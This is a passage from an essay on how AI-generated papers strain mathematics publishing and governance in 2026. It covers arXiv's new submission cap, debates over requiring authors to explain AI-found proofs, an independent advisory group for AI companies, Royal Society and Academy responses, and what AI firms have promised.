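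Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal reviews it. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable, and AI has given them far more to check. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 figure includes physics, computer science and other fields as well as mathematics. The archive also received almost 9,000 support requests that month.

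On 1 October arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two new papers a month. A submitter may have no more than three papers under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Because arXiv runs the archive, it can enforce this limit by itself, whereas no one can enforce most of the Declaration alone. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, about 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may have prevented a larger increase, and one month is too short to judge it. But it can't do much about authors who have gone from writing two papers a year to one a month, since they remain well within it.

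Co-authors can also easily get around the rule by taking turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noticed the next day. The rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so five people who always write together could still post ten papers a month. OpenAI avoided the archive altogether by putting its 722 October manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One person submitting them to arXiv at the permitted rate would have needed 30 years.

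Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle behind the limit. She accepts that moderators are under great pressure, but thinks arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Researchers who move from one question to the next in days instead of months have to wait, however good their papers are. This is the clearest case of a rule that could slow discovery, although researchers can still put papers on their own websites. The harm would be greater if employers and other scientists ignored papers that were not on arXiv.

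A rule aimed at bad papers would be fairer than one aimed at frequent authors, but harder to apply. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for people whose submissions contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Moderators can spot an invented reference fairly quickly, but it takes an expert to recognise that a correct theorem is pointless.

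### Results that their authors cannot explain

Limits on papers and AI statements don't help if nobody understands a paper, including its authors. Tao's call in November to judge mathematicians at the blackboard suggests that authors who cannot explain a result should not publish it. Alper and colleagues had already made a milder suggestion, that professional organisations could require people to describe the central arguments that AI had found.

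Editors could apply the principle by asking for a two-page account of the main idea or a short talk with questions. Such a requirement would have spared the young mathematician whose work stalled for weeks because of an AI-written paper that its authors couldn't explain. No journal seems to have tested such a rule, and an author could use AI to rehearse a prepared talk. Live questions would be a better test but would take more of the referees' time.

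Applied strictly, the principle would also hold back important truths. It might have kept specialists from seeing ChatGPT's proof of Erdős problem 1196, where they found a method they could use elsewhere. It might also have kept number theorists from relying on the Riemann hypothesis.

Some mathematicians suspect their colleagues are protecting their own interests. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits that he too fears for his job. But he complains that many recent statements mix up such fears with the purpose of research, which he thinks is to enlarge public knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but he would not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

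His criticism is strongest against Tao's September proposal to put some kinds of problem off limits to AI, which would delay answers for the sake of the people looking for them. It applies less well to the Declaration, because a guild keeps outsiders from practising a trade, while Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to welcome people from other disciplines and explain the profession's standards to them.

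The explanation principle could meet most of Juhász's objection if it applied to credit for a result but not to its release. Anyone could post a theorem that Lean had checked, with a note that nobody could yet explain the proof, so mathematicians would have the answer at once. Journals and hiring committees would give credit only to whoever explained the proof.

### Who speaks for mathematicians

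Journals have some power over authors but almost none over AI companies. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have a recognised place in academic and public policymaking but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their subject. The Fields medallists' declaration in September didn't give them such a role.

Ten days after that declaration, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) introduced itself in a guest post on Tao's blog. OpenAI had approached some of its members about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to advise any AI company with a large effect on mathematics. The nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann,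 Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They take no payment and have promised to publish their recommendations.

The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results from an internal model, and it asked other mathematicians for suggestions. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts fifteen days later, which left very little time to consult mathematicians about work in nearly every subfield. The release alone doesn't show whether the company took the advice, but the writing, which Frank Calegari called atrocious, suggests that nobody made readability a condition of release.

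The members had no power to impose one, and their post says that each company remains responsible for its own decisions. Their influence depends on their reputations and on OpenAI wanting mathematicians to think well of it. All nine are established academics at leading institutions in Europe and the United States, so the people with the most to lose from AI have to rely on others to speak for them.

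In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking him to declare an AI "emergency". Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, quotes their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its consequences for civilisation. AI executives had warned of a 10 per cent chance that the technology would cause human extinction within a decade. The letter also described how the leading models had gone in three months from the level of a strong student to solving several open questions. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter.

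The Society responded with a meeting on 29 October, though Luckhurst doubts this was what the signatories had in mind. About 300 people filled the hall in London and at least 700 more followed online. Ben Green, who organised the meeting with Jon Keating, opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* The attendance showed how worried the profession was. But the letter was about a danger to everyone, and a day of talks about mathematics could do little about that. Only governments can regulate AI companies, though the Royal Society can press ministers to act.

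Another British body, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, published a report at the end of October. Tao (2026) reproduces its summary in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. As AI takes over technical work, the Academy expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas, judging whether AI's results are reliable, and turning discoveries into something useful. Its priorities are education and skills, independent verification, access to AI, research assessment, publication, and the infrastructure that preserves mathematical knowledge.

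The forecast is the weakest part, because AI had already supplied key ideas for many of the problems OpenAI released that month, and Lean can check a formal proof more reliably than a person can. The priorities would still make sense if the forecast were wrong. Students at poorer universities need access to good models whether or not people keep supplying ideas, and somebody independent of the companies has to maintain the libraries and run the checks. Most of this costs money, so whether it happens depends on governments and universities rather than on the Academy.

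### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific promise, to take responsibility for the correctness of its proofs. It kept that promise in October by quickly withdrawing or correcting faulty manuscripts. It also accepted an advisory group it did not control.

OpenAI has a poorer record on crediting earlier work. On the same web page where it praised the Declaration's signatories, it presented papers whose citations fell well short of scholarly standards, according to *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* by Miller (2026), a mathematician at Yeshiva University. Miller wrote this a month before the dispute over credit for the Navier-Stokes proof. Better citations would cost OpenAI very little compared with the computing it pays for.

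Google DeepMind has given mathematicians useful tools, including its translation of the Clay problems into Lean, and Anthropic's practice of naming Claude at least makes AI's role visible. But neither company appears to have publicly committed to how it will release results or credit the people whose ideas it uses, so mathematicians have no such commitment to hold them to.

The companies' promises of money have been less dependable. The students who planned the Caltech Mathathon asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting about $50,000, and got the full amount. OpenAI pledged the same. The letter against the event warned, among other things, that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. After the letter, OpenAI abruptly dropped its sponsorship, Quanta Magazine reports. Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways soon afterwards.

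A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding of the student competition. Critics of the event could count this as a success, since they had wanted the companies to have less influence. Alper and colleagues want something similar on a much larger scale, with public laboratories for automated mathematics that don't depend on industry for money. Only governments are likely to fund these laboratories.
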